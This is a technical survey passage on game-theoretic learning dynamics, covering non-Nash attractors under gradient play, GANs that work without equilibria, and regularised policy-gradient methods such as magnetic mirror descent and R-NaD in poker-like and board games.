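At a local Nash equilibrium, no player can lower its cost by a small change to its own parameters. This requires that ω(x) = 0 and that no player's cost curves downwards in that player's own parameters. Mazumdar and colleagues call the point a differential Nash equilibrium if every player's cost curves strictly upwards in those parameters. In almost all games with smooth costs, every local Nash equilibrium is a differential Nash equilibrium.

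With two players and one parameter each, J has rows (p, q) and (r, s). The entries p and s are the curvatures of each player's objective in its own parameter, while q and r measure how each player's gradient changes with the other player's parameter.

- A stationary point is a differential Nash equilibrium if p > 0 and s > 0.
- It is an attractor if p + s > 0 and ps − qr > 0.

The equilibrium test ignores q and r because it holds the other player still. Under gradient play the other player also moves, so the second test uses all four entries. Here are three games in which the tests disagree at the origin, where x₁ = x₂ = 0, with numbers chosen to fit constructions by Mazumdar and colleagues:

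| Example | Player 1's cost | Player 2's cost | Rows of J | Eigenvalues | Local Nash equilibrium? | Under gradient play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-sum | x₁² + 3x₁x₂ | −x₂²/2 − x₁x₂ | (2, 3), (−1, −1) | 0.5 ± 0.87i | No | Attractor |
| Zero-sum | x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + x₂²/2 | The same with the sign reversed | (2, 2), (−2, −1) | 0.5 ± 1.32i | No | Attractor |
| Potential | x₁²/2 + 2x₁x₂ | x₂²/2 + 2x₁x₂ | (1, 2), (2, 1) | 3 and −1 | Yes | Saddle |

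### Attractors that are not equilibria

In the general-sum example, player 2's cost against x₁ = 0 is −x₂²/2. This falls whichever way player 2 moves from 0, so x₂ = 0 is the worst choice. Players who start near the origin still converge to it. Suppose player 2 moves to 0.1. Player 1's gradient then pushes x₁ towards −0.15, the best response. Once x₁ passes −0.1, player 2's gradient changes sign and player 2 moves back towards 0. The players spiral in because player 1's response to each departure makes it worse for player 2 than staying at 0.

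The zero-sum example behaves in the same way. Player 1 minimises f = x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + x₂²/2 and player 2 maximises it. When x₁ = 0, player 2's payoff is x₂²/2, so player 2 would gain by moving away from the origin in either direction, but the origin still attracts both players.

If strategies are unbounded, player 2 can gain any amount by deviating in either game. If strategies must lie between −1 and 1, player 2 can gain ½ at the origin by switching to 1 or −1, and player 1 can gain nothing, so exploitability there is ¼. In both games, the only equilibrium has player 1 at 0 and player 2 choosing −1 or 1 with equal probability. Gradient play takes player 1 to its equilibrium strategy, but player 2 cannot reach its own because it holds a single number and cannot randomise.

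Mazumdar and colleagues question whether such attractors are relevant to the game and see them as artifacts of the players' algorithms. The examples partly support this view. If player 2 takes steps γ times as large as player 1's, the second row of J is multiplied by γ, and the diagonal entries of J sum to 2 − γ in both games. Once γ exceeds 2, the origin repels the players, although the game has not changed.

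Some of these attractors are still local solutions if one player moves first. Suppose player 2 in the zero-sum example has to commit to x₂, and player 1 then replies with the best response, x₁ = −x₂. Player 2 earns −x₂²/2 and does best at 0, the point that attracts gradient play. But *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (2019) proves that, for any fixed ratio of the players' step sizes, some zero-sum games have stable points that are not local solutions of this kind, whichever player moves first. If the maximising player's step size grows without limit relative to the minimising player's, the points that stay stable are the local solutions in which the minimising player moves first, apart from degenerate cases.

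### An equilibrium that players avoid

In the potential example, each player's best response to 0 is 0, so the origin is a Nash equilibrium even when players may make large changes. Under gradient play,

d(x₁ + x₂)/dt = −3(x₁ + x₂)

d(x₁ − x₂)/dt = x₁ − x₂

The sum of the two strategies shrinks quickly, but their difference grows, for example from 0.01 to 1 in about 4.6 units of time. The players reach the origin only if they start with x₁ = x₂, which has probability zero if they start at random, even within a tiny disc around the equilibrium.

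Both players benefit from avoiding this equilibrium. If strategies must lie between −1 and 1, they end at (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Both points are equilibria at which each player has a cost of −1.5, compared with 0 at the origin. The function φ = x₁²/2 + 2x₁x₂ + x₂²/2 falls throughout, because each player's gradient equals the gradient of φ in that player's parameter. Games with such a function are called potential games. Exploitability, by contrast, rises from 0 to 1/6 and then falls back to 0 as the players move out from the origin along the line x₁ = −x₂.

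This equilibrium is unstable under the dynamics, meaning that players who start near it move away. Mazumdar and colleagues point out that equilibria like this one are nonetheless structurally stable, meaning that a small change to the costs moves the equilibrium only slightly and doesn't alter its character. With 1.9 in place of 2 in both costs, for example, the eigenvalues are 2.9 and −0.9. Structural stability makes the problem more serious, because players would still move away from the equilibrium if the costs were slightly different.

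### Which guarantees hold in which games

The results of Mazumdar and colleagues depend on the class of game:

| Class of game | Does every differential Nash equilibrium attract? | Is every attractor a local Nash equilibrium? | Can play cycle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-sum | No | No | Yes |
| Two-player zero-sum | Yes | No | Yes |
| Potential | No | Yes | No |

With one parameter per player, these answers follow from the two tests. In a zero-sum game r = −q, so ps − qr equals ps + q². If p and s are both positive, so is this sum, and the equilibrium attracts at any ratio of learning speeds, unlike the origin in the zero-sum example. A point can also attract when s is negative, if p and q² are large enough. The theorem doesn't apply to matching pennies because both players' own curvatures are zero at the equilibrium.

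In a potential game q = r, so ps > q² at any attractor. Then p and s have the same sign, and because their sum is positive, both are positive. Every attractor is therefore a local equilibrium. But a local equilibrium is not an attractor if the interaction is strong enough that q² > ps, as in the potential example, where ps = 1 and q² = 4.

Neither guarantee holds in general-sum games. Mazumdar and colleagues note that gradient play with only three players can reproduce the Lorenz system, a classic chaotic system.

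The set of starting points from which gradient play converges to a saddle has zero volume if the costs have bounded second derivatives and the steps are small. In the potential example, this set is the line x₁ = x₂. The proof shows that each update is an invertible map, which cannot map a region with positive volume into a set of zero volume. The conclusion also holds for noisy gradients if they are correct on average, the noise pushes in every direction and the steps shrink at a suitable rate. In a potential game, if play converges from every starting point, it therefore converges to a local equilibrium with probability one, even if the players don't know the potential. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) extends the instability of saddle equilibria in potential games to any continuous learning rule for which the potential is a strict Lyapunov function outside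 the equilibria.

Daskalakis and Panageas found non-Nash attractors in zero-sum games at about the same time. They also proved that every point stable under gradient play is stable under the optimistic method if the steps are small enough. So although the optimistic method eliminates the orbits in matching pennies, it keeps the non-Nash attractors.

These results matter for any argument that assumes training has reached an equilibrium. For example, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which outlines how a developer might argue that a system trained through debate is safe, explicitly assumes that training has converged to a local equilibrium and that this equilibrium is approximately global. Gradient play guarantees neither, and exploitability can be high even at a local equilibrium because it also counts what players could gain from large changes in strategy.

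### How often policy gradient avoids the equilibrium

To see whether avoided equilibria are rare, Mazumdar and colleagues turned to linear-quadratic games, a standard test problem from control theory. Two players steer a shared state z, which consists of two numbers:

z(t+1) = Az(t) + B₁u₁(t) + B₂u₂(t)

Player i's control is uᵢ = −Kᵢz, so each player learns two parameters. Each player's cost is a sum over time of weighted squares of the state and of that player's own control. Gradient play in these games is a form of policy gradient, and one can find a global equilibrium by solving a set of matrix equations.

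The researchers varied two weights in player 2's cost. For each setting they drew 1,000 random matrices A with entries between 0 and 1, computed an equilibrium for each, and checked the eigenvalues of the Jacobian. They ran the experiment ten times. In the worst setting, about 25 per cent of the systems had a global equilibrium that was a saddle, so policy gradient would almost surely avoid it.

The lower end of the range is less clear, because the paper gives it as 0 per cent in one sentence and as at least 5 per cent for all the weights tested in another. A companion paper may explain the difference. In *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games*, Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues (2019) also varied b, the first entry of B₂. They found at least 5 per cent whenever b was 0, but no cases in a run that varied b between −0.5 and 0.5. The 0 per cent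 probably comes from that run, although its range includes b = 0, so the two findings aren't fully consistent. All the figures come from one family of small systems, so they are little guide to how common the problem is elsewhere.

The companion paper also proves that, under mild conditions, every stationary point in these games is a Nash equilibrium. If the equilibrium is unique and the players avoid it, they therefore cannot converge to any point. In two of the sampled games, the researchers started both players near the equilibrium, and the players moved away and settled into a cycle. Their average strategies didn't converge to the equilibrium either. This is worse than matching pennies, where averaging over the orbit recovers the equilibrium. Smaller steps would not help, because the cycles can occur with arbitrarily small ones.

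Policy gradient does better in some related settings. With a single player it converges to the optimum, and a projected version converges to an equilibrium in zero-sum linear-quadratic games. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (2026) cites a later proof that natural policy gradient converges globally in general-sum linear-quadratic games with a finite time horizon. Natural policy gradient rescales each step according to how strongly the parameters affect the policy. *Learning Distributed Equilibria in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games* (2026) analyses the convergence of ordinary policy gradient in games close to potential games. The negative result therefore applies to a particular update and class of games, and a different update or more structure can sometimes avoid it.

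### An algorithm that only equilibria attract

One response is to change the update so that non-Nash points no longer attract. Mazumdar, Jordan and Sastry (2019), in *On Finding Local Nash Equilibria (and Only Local Nash Equilibria)*, do this for two-player zero-sum games with a method they call local symplectic surgery. In such games J is the sum of two parts. A symmetric part S contains each player's own curvature, and an antisymmetric part contains the interaction between the players. An attractor that isn't an equilibrium owes its stability entirely to the interaction, so the method removes that part. In its simplest form the rule is

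dx/dt = −½(ω + J′J⁻¹ω)

where J′ is the transpose of J. At a small displacement d from a stationary point, ω is approximately Jd, so the correction J′J⁻¹ω is approximately J′d. The players then follow −½(J + J′)d, which equals −Sd. A point attracts them only if all the curvatures in S are positive, which makes it a differential Nash equilibrium. In the zero-sum example S has the entries 2 and −1, so the origin becomes a saddle and player 2 escapes from it. The eigenvalues of S are also real, so the players don't oscillate near an equilibrium.

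Inverting J takes too much computation for a neural network. The practical version instead estimates the correction with a second, faster learning process, so each step takes about the same order of computation as ordinary gradient play.

On a test function with three local equilibria and one non-Nash attractor, ordinary gradient play converged to any of the four, depending on where it started, while the new method converged only to the equilibria. The researchers also trained a small GAN to reproduce eight clusters of points. From the same initial weights, the new method learned all eight clusters, while gradient play soon collapsed onto only some of them.

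Mazumdar, Jordan and Sastry note that their analysis covers only the neighbourhoods of stationary points, so the method may still cycle elsewhere, and that it may diverge if the game has no local equilibrium. They add that the method uses second derivatives, which makes it slower than methods that need only gradients. The theorem excludes games like matching pennies, where J has no symmetric part. In these games, the correction in the simplest form of the rule cancels the gradient, so the players stay where they are.

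Recent work on methods of this type includes *Second-Order Algorithms for Finding Local Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Games* (2024) and *A Low-Rank Symplectic Gradient Adjustment Method for Computing Nash Equilibria* (2025). The 2025 paper builds on symplectic gradient adjustment, which was designed to reduce oscillation. Mazumdar, Jordan and Sastry had shown that the original version can converge to non-Nash points.

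### Games without an equilibrium

A method whose only attractors are equilibria is of little use in a game that has none. Nash's existence theorem applies to finite games in which players may randomise. A player in gradient play instead holds one set of parameters, and *Robust equilibria in continuous games* (2025) notes that a game may have no equilibrium unless each player's cost is convex in that player's own strategy. The general-sum and zero-sum examples have no equilibrium without randomisation, even when strategies must lie between −1 and 1, because their only equilibrium requires a coin toss.

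Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020), in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*, prove that the game between a GAN's two networks can lack a Nash equilibrium. The generator produces fake data, and the discriminator judges it. In their example, the real data follow a bell curve, and the generator can produce only narrower bell curves. They show that this game has no equilibrium under several standard versions of the GAN objective.

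A rough explanation is that when the two curves share the same centre, points far from the centre are more likely to be real, and the best discriminator rates them accordingly. The generator then gains by shifting all of its output to one side. The discriminator has to change its ratings in response, and the generator can gain by moving again. If the generator can reproduce the data exactly, an equilibrium exists, because the discriminator can do no better than guess. Modern GANs usually restrict the generator, so this equilibrium is not guaranteed.

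Researchers who cannot count on Nash equilibria often settle for a weaker target, first-order equilibria, where no player can improve its payoff to first order by any permitted small change. In *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria*, Soleymani, Farina and colleagues (2026) construct a quadratic zero-sum game with three parameters per player. In this game, no continuous, deterministic learning rule can both stay at every first-order equilibrium and make the whole set of them a stable attractor for all starting points.

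### GANs that work without reaching equilibrium

GANs also probably don't need to reach an equilibrium. Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, trained GANs with two common objectives on a toy mixture of two bell curves, images of handwritten digits and small colour photographs. At the best point of each run, they computed the largest eigenvalues of the Jacobian and of each player's own curvature matrix. The GANs performed well even though the generator was always at a saddle point of its own loss, where some small change would lower the loss if the discriminator were held fixed. The Jacobians also had large imaginary eigenvalues, so the rotation in matching pennies occurs in realistic training too.

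Berard and colleagues compare the situation to a ball on a saddle-shaped surface. The ball rolls off if the surface is still but can stay at the centre if the surface rotates fast enough. In a GAN, the discriminator provides the rotation by changing its parameters whenever the generator starts to move, much as player 1 does in the general-sum example.

There is good evidence that these points are not equilibria, because a single clearly negative curvature is enough to show this. The evidence that they are attractors is weaker, because every eigenvalue would need to have a positive real part and the researchers computed only the largest ones. Some of the end points had eigenvalues with negative real parts, so they were unstable, but they performed about as well as the others.

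Farnia and Ozdaglar tested the same idea more directly by training three standard GANs on two image datasets for 200,000 generator updates each, then freezing the discriminator and training the generator for another 10,000. The generator's loss dropped rapidly in all six experiments, which could not have happened at a local equilibrium. The generator had learned to exploit the fixed discriminator, as a best response does, and its images completely lost their quality.

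This conflicts with the view of Mazumdar, Jordan and Sastry, who describe the optimal solution for a GAN as a local Nash equilibrium and regard fast convergence to other points as undesirable. The disagreement depends largely on whether the generator can reproduce the data. If it can, the ideal generator is part of an equilibrium, but with the restricted generators used in practice, there may be no equilibrium. Mazumdar, Jordan and Sastry's experiment with eight clusters shows that a different update can give a better result in a small GAN, while the larger experiments show that good results don't require an equilibrium. *On the Nash equilibrium of moment-matching GANs for stationary Gaussian processes* (2022) says that why GANs do well at non-Nash points is an open problem.

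Farnia and Ozdaglar propose a different target, the proximal equilibrium. They evaluate each generator after the discriminator responds, with a penalty that keeps the response close to the current discriminator. For the Wasserstein GAN, a widely used version, they prove that the generator closest to the real data can be part of such an equilibrium.

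## Regularised policy gradients in games of hidden information

Cycling is a more serious fault in a poker program than in a GAN. A GAN can produce good images without reaching an equilibrium, but a poker program that cycles may have a policy that is easy to exploit at any moment. Averaging past policies would help in a two-player zero-sum game, but neural networks are awkward to average. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to make the last iterate converge. The most successful so far is regularisation, in which each player maximises its payoff minus a penalty for moving far from a reference policy. The penalty damps the cycling but also changes which policies the players converge to.

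### How a penalty damps the cycle

In matching pennies, let a and b again be the amounts by which the two players' probabilities of showing heads exceed ½. Suppose each player also pays a penalty of c/2 times the square of its own amount. Gradient play then becomes

da/dt = 4b − ca

db/dt = −4a − cb

The payoff terms still cancel in the rate of change of a² + b², but the penalty terms leave −2c(a² + b²). The players therefore spiral into the equilibrium, and their distance from it shrinks in proportion to e^(−ct).

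Each step of size η multiplies a² + b² by (1 − cη)² + 16η². If η = 0.01 and c = 1, the distance halves about every 75 steps, whereas without the penalty it doubles about every 870 steps. The penalty has to be strong enough to offset the outward drift that finite steps cause, which at η = 0.01 requires c of at least about 0.08.

### Magnetic mirror descent

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, study a method of this kind called magnetic mirror descent. Let Qₜ(a) be the expected payoff of action a when everyone otherwise follows their current policies. The player's next policy is the π that maximises

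[average of Qₜ(a) under π] − α · KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) · KL(π, πₜ)

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, which is zero only if they are identical. The three terms work as follows:

- **Payoff.** The first term favours actions that do well against the current opponent.
- **Reference.** The second is the penalty for differing from a reference policy ρ, which Sokota and colleagues call the magnet. Its strength α is the temperature. If ρ is uniform, this term is the same as an entropy bonus, a reward for choosing at random, apart from a constant.
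- **Step size.** The third keeps the new policy close to the current one, πₜ. It vanishes once the policy stops changing, so it affects the speed of learning but not the policy at which learning can stop.

The solution has a closed form:

πₜ₊₁(a) ∝ [πₜ(a) · ρ(a)^(αη) · e^(ηQₜ(a))]^(1/(1+αη))

Setting πₜ₊₁ = πₜ = π gives π(a) ∝ ρ(a) · e^(Q(a)/α). Such a policy plays better actions more often but never plays the best one with certainty. When both players' policies have this form and ρ is uniform, the players are at a quantal response equilibrium, which McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995.

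Sokota and colleagues prove that in a two-player zero-sum matrix game the last iterate converges to the regularised equilibrium. If L is the largest payoff in absolute value and η is at most α/L², each step divides the KL divergence between that equilibrium and the current policies by at least 1 + αη. The divergence is therefore a Lyapunov function for the process. The proof requires α > 0.

In games with several decision points, the theorem covers a version that works with whole strategies. The simpler version, which applies the update separately at each decision point, has no such proof, but in experiments on small games it converged and was competitive with counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR).

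### The shifted equilibrium

In matching pennies, a uniform reference policy is already the equilibrium, so the penalty does no harm. That is a coincidence. Consider a zero-sum game in which the row player earns:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Row 2 | −1 | 1 |

Let x be the probability of row 1 and y the probability of column 1. Row 1 earns 5y − 2 more than row 2, and column 1 costs the column player 5x − 2 more than column 2. At equilibrium both differences are zero, so x = y = 0.4, and the value of the game is 0.2. With a uniform reference policy, the players settle instead where

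x = 1 / (1 + e^(−(5y − 2)/α))

y = 1 / (1 + e^((5x − 2)/α))

At α = 1, the solution is x ≈ 0.489 and y ≈ 0.391. The row player could earn 0.218 against this y by switching to row 2, and the column player could hold the row player to 0.023 against this x by switching to column 2. Exploitability is half the difference between these two payoffs, about 0.098.

At the true equilibrium both actions earn the same, so the payoffs don't oppose the penalty's pull towards an even mix. The row player drifts from 0.4 towards 0.5, and the column player responds by using column 1 slightly less, even though its own penalty pulls the other way. Players who start at the true equilibrium therefore move away from it, and exploitability rises from 0 to 0.098. So exploitability is not a Lyapunov function for this process, although the divergence from the shifted equilibrium is.

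Lowering the temperature reduces the bias but slows learning. The last column applies the theorem to this game with the largest step it allows:

| Temperature α | Probabilities x and y | Exploitability | Steps guaranteed to cut the divergence 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.489, 0.391 | 0.098 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 0.449, 0.380 | 0.070 | 76 |
| 0.1 | 0.409, 0.393 | 0.016 | about 1,850 |
| 0.01 | 0.401, 0.399 | 0.0016 | about 184,000 |

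At low temperatures α, exploitability here is about 0.16α, but the number of steps needed for the guarantee grows like 1/α². One compromise, called annealing, is to start with a strong penalty and weaken it during training.

### Moving the reference policy

The alternative is to keep the penalty strong and move the reference policy. Holeček and Lisý (2026), in *NashDreamer*, describe the best-known method of this kind, regularised Nash dynamics (R-NaD), which is also the basis of the Stratego program DeepNash. It repeats three steps:

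1. Fix a reference policy for each player and subtract the KL penalty from the player's payoff, crediting it to the opponent so that the game remains zero-sum.
2. Train until the players are close to the equilibrium of this modified game.
3. Make the resulting policies the new reference policies.

In the game above, with α kept at 1 and each modified game solved exactly, the results are:

| Stage | x | y | Exploitability |
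|---|---|---|---|
| Start (uniform) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.489 | 0.391 | 0.098 |
| 2 | 0.432 | 0.354 | 0.078 |
| 3 | 0.390 | 0.366 | 0.049 |
| 4 | 0.379 | 0.391 | 0.041 |
| 5 | 0.387 | 0.407 | 0.030 |

The players still circle the equilibrium, but each stage brings them a little over a third closer to it. If a stage leaves the policies unchanged, each policy matches its reference, so the penalty has no effect and every action in use must earn the same payoff. The bias therefore disappears even though the penalty's weight is not reduced. Holeček and Lisý note that R-NaD provably converges to a Nash equilibrium, whereas magnetic mirror descent is guaranteed to converge only to a quantal response equilibrium.

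### Best iterates and last iterates

These results still leave a gap between theory and ordinary policy-gradient training, which learns from sampled games. CFR and many of its relatives rely on counterfactual values. Estimating these from samples requires dividing by the probability of reaching a decision point, so the estimates can become very large when that probability is small. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024) avoid this division in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*. They weight the penalty at each decision point by the probability that play reaches it. The payoffs carry the same weight, so a player can estimate both from one sampled game.

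They prove that, with high probability, the divergences between the players' policies and a regularised equilibrium add up to at most the order of √T over T rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors. The average divergence is then at most of order 1/√T, and in at least one round the divergence is no larger than this average. This guarantee, called best-iterate convergence, is weaker than last-iterate convergence because that round may come in the middle of training and the final policies may be worse.

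A policy-gradient method computes no best responses, so unlike exploitability descent, it does not keep a record of its best policy during training. Liu and colleagues suggest computing exploitability regularly during training, which is possible only in sufficiently small games. The policy found this way is close to the equilibrium of a penalised game. That equilibrium's exploitability in the original game is at most proportional to the strength of the penalty, consistent with the example above.

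The theorem also requires every action to keep some minimum probability, and steps to be smaller at early decision points than at later ones, so that later situations change slowly enough to learn about. It covers policies stored as tables. In experiments on four small games, Liu and colleagues used the same step size at every decision point, and their method still reached lower exploitability than magnetic mirror descent and sampled versions of CFR.

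### The 7,000-run comparison

Magnetic mirror descent has much in common with standard policy-gradient methods such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO also raises expected payoff, usually with an entropy bonus, and limits the size of each update by clipping. Rudolph and colleagues therefore suspected that PPO's poor reputation in games of hidden information came from poor tuning. They hypothesised that generic policy-gradient methods, properly tuned, do at least as well as deep learning methods based on fictitious play, double oracle or CFR.

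To test it they needed games that were large enough to be interesting but still allowed exact exploitability. They wrote fast best-response code for five:

| Game | Situations in which a player may act | Value to the first player |
|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice, two five-sided dice each | 15.7 million | 0.018 |
| Dark Hex, 3×3 board | 6.1 million | 1 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex, 3×3 board | 27.3 million | 0.384 |
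| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 6.0 million | 0.667 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 23.3 million | 0.550 |

In the dark and phantom games, players cannot see each other's moves. A player who tries to take an occupied cell may choose again in the ordinary versions but loses the turn in the abrupt ones. The code computes a policy's exploitability in less than two minutes. Leduc poker, which much of the earlier literature relied on, has only 936 information sets by Rudolph and colleagues' count.

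Rudolph and colleagues first tuned the algorithms by trying 50 randomly chosen settings for each of seven algorithms in each game, with three random seeds per setting, for a total of 5,250 runs. They then evaluated the five settings with the lowest average exploitability for each algorithm and game, running each with ten new seeds, for another 1,750 runs. The new seeds matter because the best of 50 settings will have ranked first partly by luck. Every run lasted 10 million game steps and used a network of the same size.

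| Algorithm | Basis | Exploitability relative to the others |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, phasic policy gradient, magnetic mirror descent | Generic policy gradients | Lowest overall, and roughly equal to one another |
| Neural fictitious self-play | Fictitious play | Close to the policy gradients in a few cases, usually higher |
| R-NaD | Regularisation with a moving reference policy | Close to the policy gradients in a few cases, usually higher |
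| PSRO | Double oracle | Mostly uncompetitive, though some Dark Hex runs found an equilibrium |
| ESCHER | CFR | Uncompetitive in every game |

Matches between the trained policies gave a similar ranking. PSRO may have partly succeeded in Dark Hex because the first player in that game has a winning strategy that involves no randomness. Training each PSRO response about twenty times as long made the results worse, probably because fewer responses fit within the 10 million steps.

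The amount of entropy regularisation mattered. The policy-gradient methods did best on average with an entropy coefficient between 0.05 and 0.2, but the PPO defaults in seven popular software libraries range from 0 to 0.01. Someone who ran PPO with default settings might well have concluded that policy gradients don't work in these games.

Rudolph and colleagues say explicitly that they have not established their hypothesis, and they list several limits:

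- They tested five games, and four of these are fairly similar to one another.
- They included only one algorithm each from the fictitious play, double oracle and CFR families, and there are dozens of variants, especially of PSRO.
- The results depend on the default settings, on which settings they tuned and how, and on the limit of 10 million steps. In preliminary experiments, every algorithm was still improving at that point.

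The search may also have favoured the policy gradients somewhat. Their default entropy coefficient of 0.05 came from earlier successful work on magnetic mirror descent, so their search began in a good region. The other methods mostly started from the defaults of existing software.

These policy gradients have low exploitability only compared with other deep learning methods that learn from sampled play. Exact solvers are far more precise wherever they can run. In a check of the magnetic mirror descent code, opponents trained against the frozen policies won about 0.14 per game in phantom tic-tac-toe and 0.20 in abrupt Dark Hex, and true best responses would win at least as much. A variant of CFR that goes through the whole game reached an exploitability of 0.0004 and 0.001 in the same games after 512 iterations.

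### Choosing the reference policy

A uniform reference policy pulls the player's policy towards every action equally, including the useless ones. Suppose a player has one good action and 100 others that each earn 2 less. At a temperature of 1, each bad action is e^(−2) ≈ 0.135 times as likely as the good one, so the bad actions take 93 per cent of the probability. If the player then repeatedly makes its current policy the new reference, as in R-NaD, their share falls to 65 per cent after the first change of reference, 20 per cent after the second and 3 per cent after the third.

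Maidment, Lanier and colleagues (2026), in *EMAgnet*, apply a similar idea to PPO. Their reference policy is a network whose weights are a moving average of the learner's own recent weights. Averaging weights doesn't generally average the policies, but here the result only has to be a reasonable place to pull towards. They compared it with two versions of PPO that anneal a uniform penalty. In the "control" games, a player has to walk across a grid to the square for its chosen action before time runs out, and a player who fails forfeits, so most sequences of moves are useless. The figures are average exploitability over 24 seeds:

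| Game | Uniform, linear annealing | Uniform, power-law annealing | Moving reference, last iterate | Moving reference, averaged network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.240 | 0.311 | 0.314 | 0.249 |
| Four-card Goofspiel | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.015 | 0.007 |
| Kuhn poker | 0.026 | 0.022 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Control rock-paper-scissors | 0.367 | 0.500 | 0.281 | 0.179 |
| Control Goofspiel | 0.683 | 0.429 | 0.280 | 0.105 |
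| Control Kuhn poker | 0.055 | 0.044 | 0.032 | 0.032 |

The moving reference did better in every game except ordinary biased rock-paper-scissors, where there was no significant difference. The averaged network was often less exploitable than the last iterate, so averaging still has some value even in a method designed to avoid it. Maidment and colleagues also found that in control rock-paper-scissors the learner kept cycling near the equilibrium without settling on it.

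*GARIP* (Savcı, 2026) compares a running average with R-NaD's periodic snapshots as the reference policy. A snapshot replaced every K steps is K/2 steps out of date on average but K steps out of date just before it is replaced, whereas the age of an exponential moving average stays roughly constant. In Savcı's experiments, training collapsed into an exploitable policy when the reference became too old, and the maximum age mattered more than the average. When both references were about 100 steps old on average, 10 of 40 runs with snapshots collapsed in a simple grid game, compared with none of 40 with the moving average. Over all the settings tested, however, the collapse rates were 25 per cent with the moving average and 32 per cent with snapshots. This difference was not statistically significant, and the two methods performed about equally well at their best settings. The moving average's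 advantage is therefore mainly that its usual settings are less likely to cause collapse.

In the matrix-game version of the method, every equilibrium is a fixed point, and every fixed point at which all actions have positive probability is an equilibrium. Savcı proves that the last iterate converges if it starts close enough to such an equilibrium. Convergence from any starting point remains a conjecture, and convergence fails if the pull is too strong. In larger games, too strong a pull can make the policy and its average converge to each other before either reaches the equilibrium, leaving the duality gap stuck at around 0.1.

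Regularisation can also be harmful. Savcı trained policies for four board games and measured how often a newly trained opponent beat each one:

| Game | Running average | Snapshots | Fixed reference | No regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 43% | 44% | 76% | 79% |
| Othello | 55% | 67% | 92% | 94% |
| Animal Shogi | 43% | 52% | 87% | 25% |
| Hex, 11×11 | 92% | 89% | 96% | 93% |

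Unregularised self-play was the hardest to beat in Animal Shogi, a small relative of chess, and won most of its games against the regularised policies. Savcı argues that self-play doesn't cycle in this game, so the penalty only hinders training. Consistent with this, unregularised self-play became steadily harder to exploit during training in Animal Shogi but made little progress in the other three games. But Animal Shogi is a single exception among four games, and both players can see the whole board in all of them.

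### Noisy estimates and hard exploration

Policy gradients depend on estimates of each action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average choice. PPO usually computes these estimates with generalised advantage estimation, which combines the outcomes of a sampled game with a network's predictions. Fan and Farina point out that the estimates include noise from random choices later in the game. In single-player problems, this noise tends to fade as the policy becomes more certain. At an equilibrium of a game with hidden information, players usually have to keep randomising, so the noise remains even if the network's predictions are perfect.

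Their remedy is to train a network that sees all the hidden information and predicts the value of each action. The estimate can then average over the actions a player might have taken later instead of relying on the one it took. On Liar's Dice and the two abrupt games from the 7,000-run comparison, this reduced exact exploitability by more than 15 per cent compared with four tuned policy-gradient methods, including magnetic mirror descent, for about 5 per cent more computation. The change gives each player a better estimate of how to improve its own payoff and does not involve computing equilibria.

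In long games, players may never reach the important situations, so Lanier and colleagues start some training games from positions recorded in earlier play. In a control version of Goofspiel where each action took 20 moves to reach, ordinary self-play learned nothing useful, while training from recorded positions continued to lower exploitability.

But starting games from recorded positions can change the equilibrium, much as a penalty does. What a player should believe about hidden information depends on how the opponent tends to reach the current position, and starting from a recorded position removes that dependence. In a game that Lanier and colleagues designed to show the problem, training only from recorded positions left exploitability above 0.7, while ordinary self-play brought it close to zero. They largely fixed this by starting half the games normally and giving the network an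 input that indicated the kind of start. They then tested the policy it had learned for normal starts.

### Exploitability as a selection criterion

An algorithm can evidently reach relatively low exploitability without being derived from a method for computing equilibria. PPO's update improves a player's payoff against its current opponent, with a bonus for randomness and a limit on the size of each step. It doesn't compute a best response to a population, track regret or average strategies, yet PPO matched or beat the methods designed to find equilibria in the 7,000-run comparison.

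Although the players' updates did not minimise exploitability, it still played a large part in these results, because the researchers used it to choose the settings. Rudolph and colleagues kept the five settings with the lowest exploitability for each algorithm and game. Maidment and colleagues searched 700 settings for each method in each environment by the same criterion, and Lanier and colleagues also selected the settings that ended with the lowest exploitability. Testing with new seeds guards against choosing a lucky run, but it doesn't show how well the methods would have done if the researchers had chosen settings without exact exploitability.

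That guidance is missing in the games where people most want to use these methods. One can reuse settings that worked in smaller games, and the entropy results suggest that some settings work across several games. Fan and Farina used the same network design and nearly the same settings in every game, changing only the batch size and the length of training. Their agent beat PerfectDou, the previous best program for the three-player card game Dou Dizhu, by an average of 0.152 points per game. In no-limit Texas hold'em, it won 33 ± 19 thousandths of a big blind per hand over a million hands against Slumbot, a strong poker program, without any search during play. Both results come from matches against particular opponents, so they don't measure how much a best response could win against the agent.

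## Go and Stratego: when the best response cannot be computed

Computing an exact best response was barely feasible for limit hold'em and is impossible in practice for Go, which has about 10¹⁷⁰ positions. A computer that checked a billion billion of them per second would need more than 10¹⁴⁴ years. Researchers therefore test how exploitable a Go program is by training an opponent to beat it and measuring how well that opponent does.

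### Learned adversaries

*Approximate exploitability* adapts AlphaZero's training method to produce such an opponent, called a learned adversary. In AlphaZero, a neural network suggests moves and predicts who will win, and a tree search improves on the suggestions by looking ahead. In self-play, the search chooses the opponent's moves as the learner would. The adversary's search instead takes the opponent's moves from the frozen policy, so it can find moves that work only because this opponent will answer them badly.

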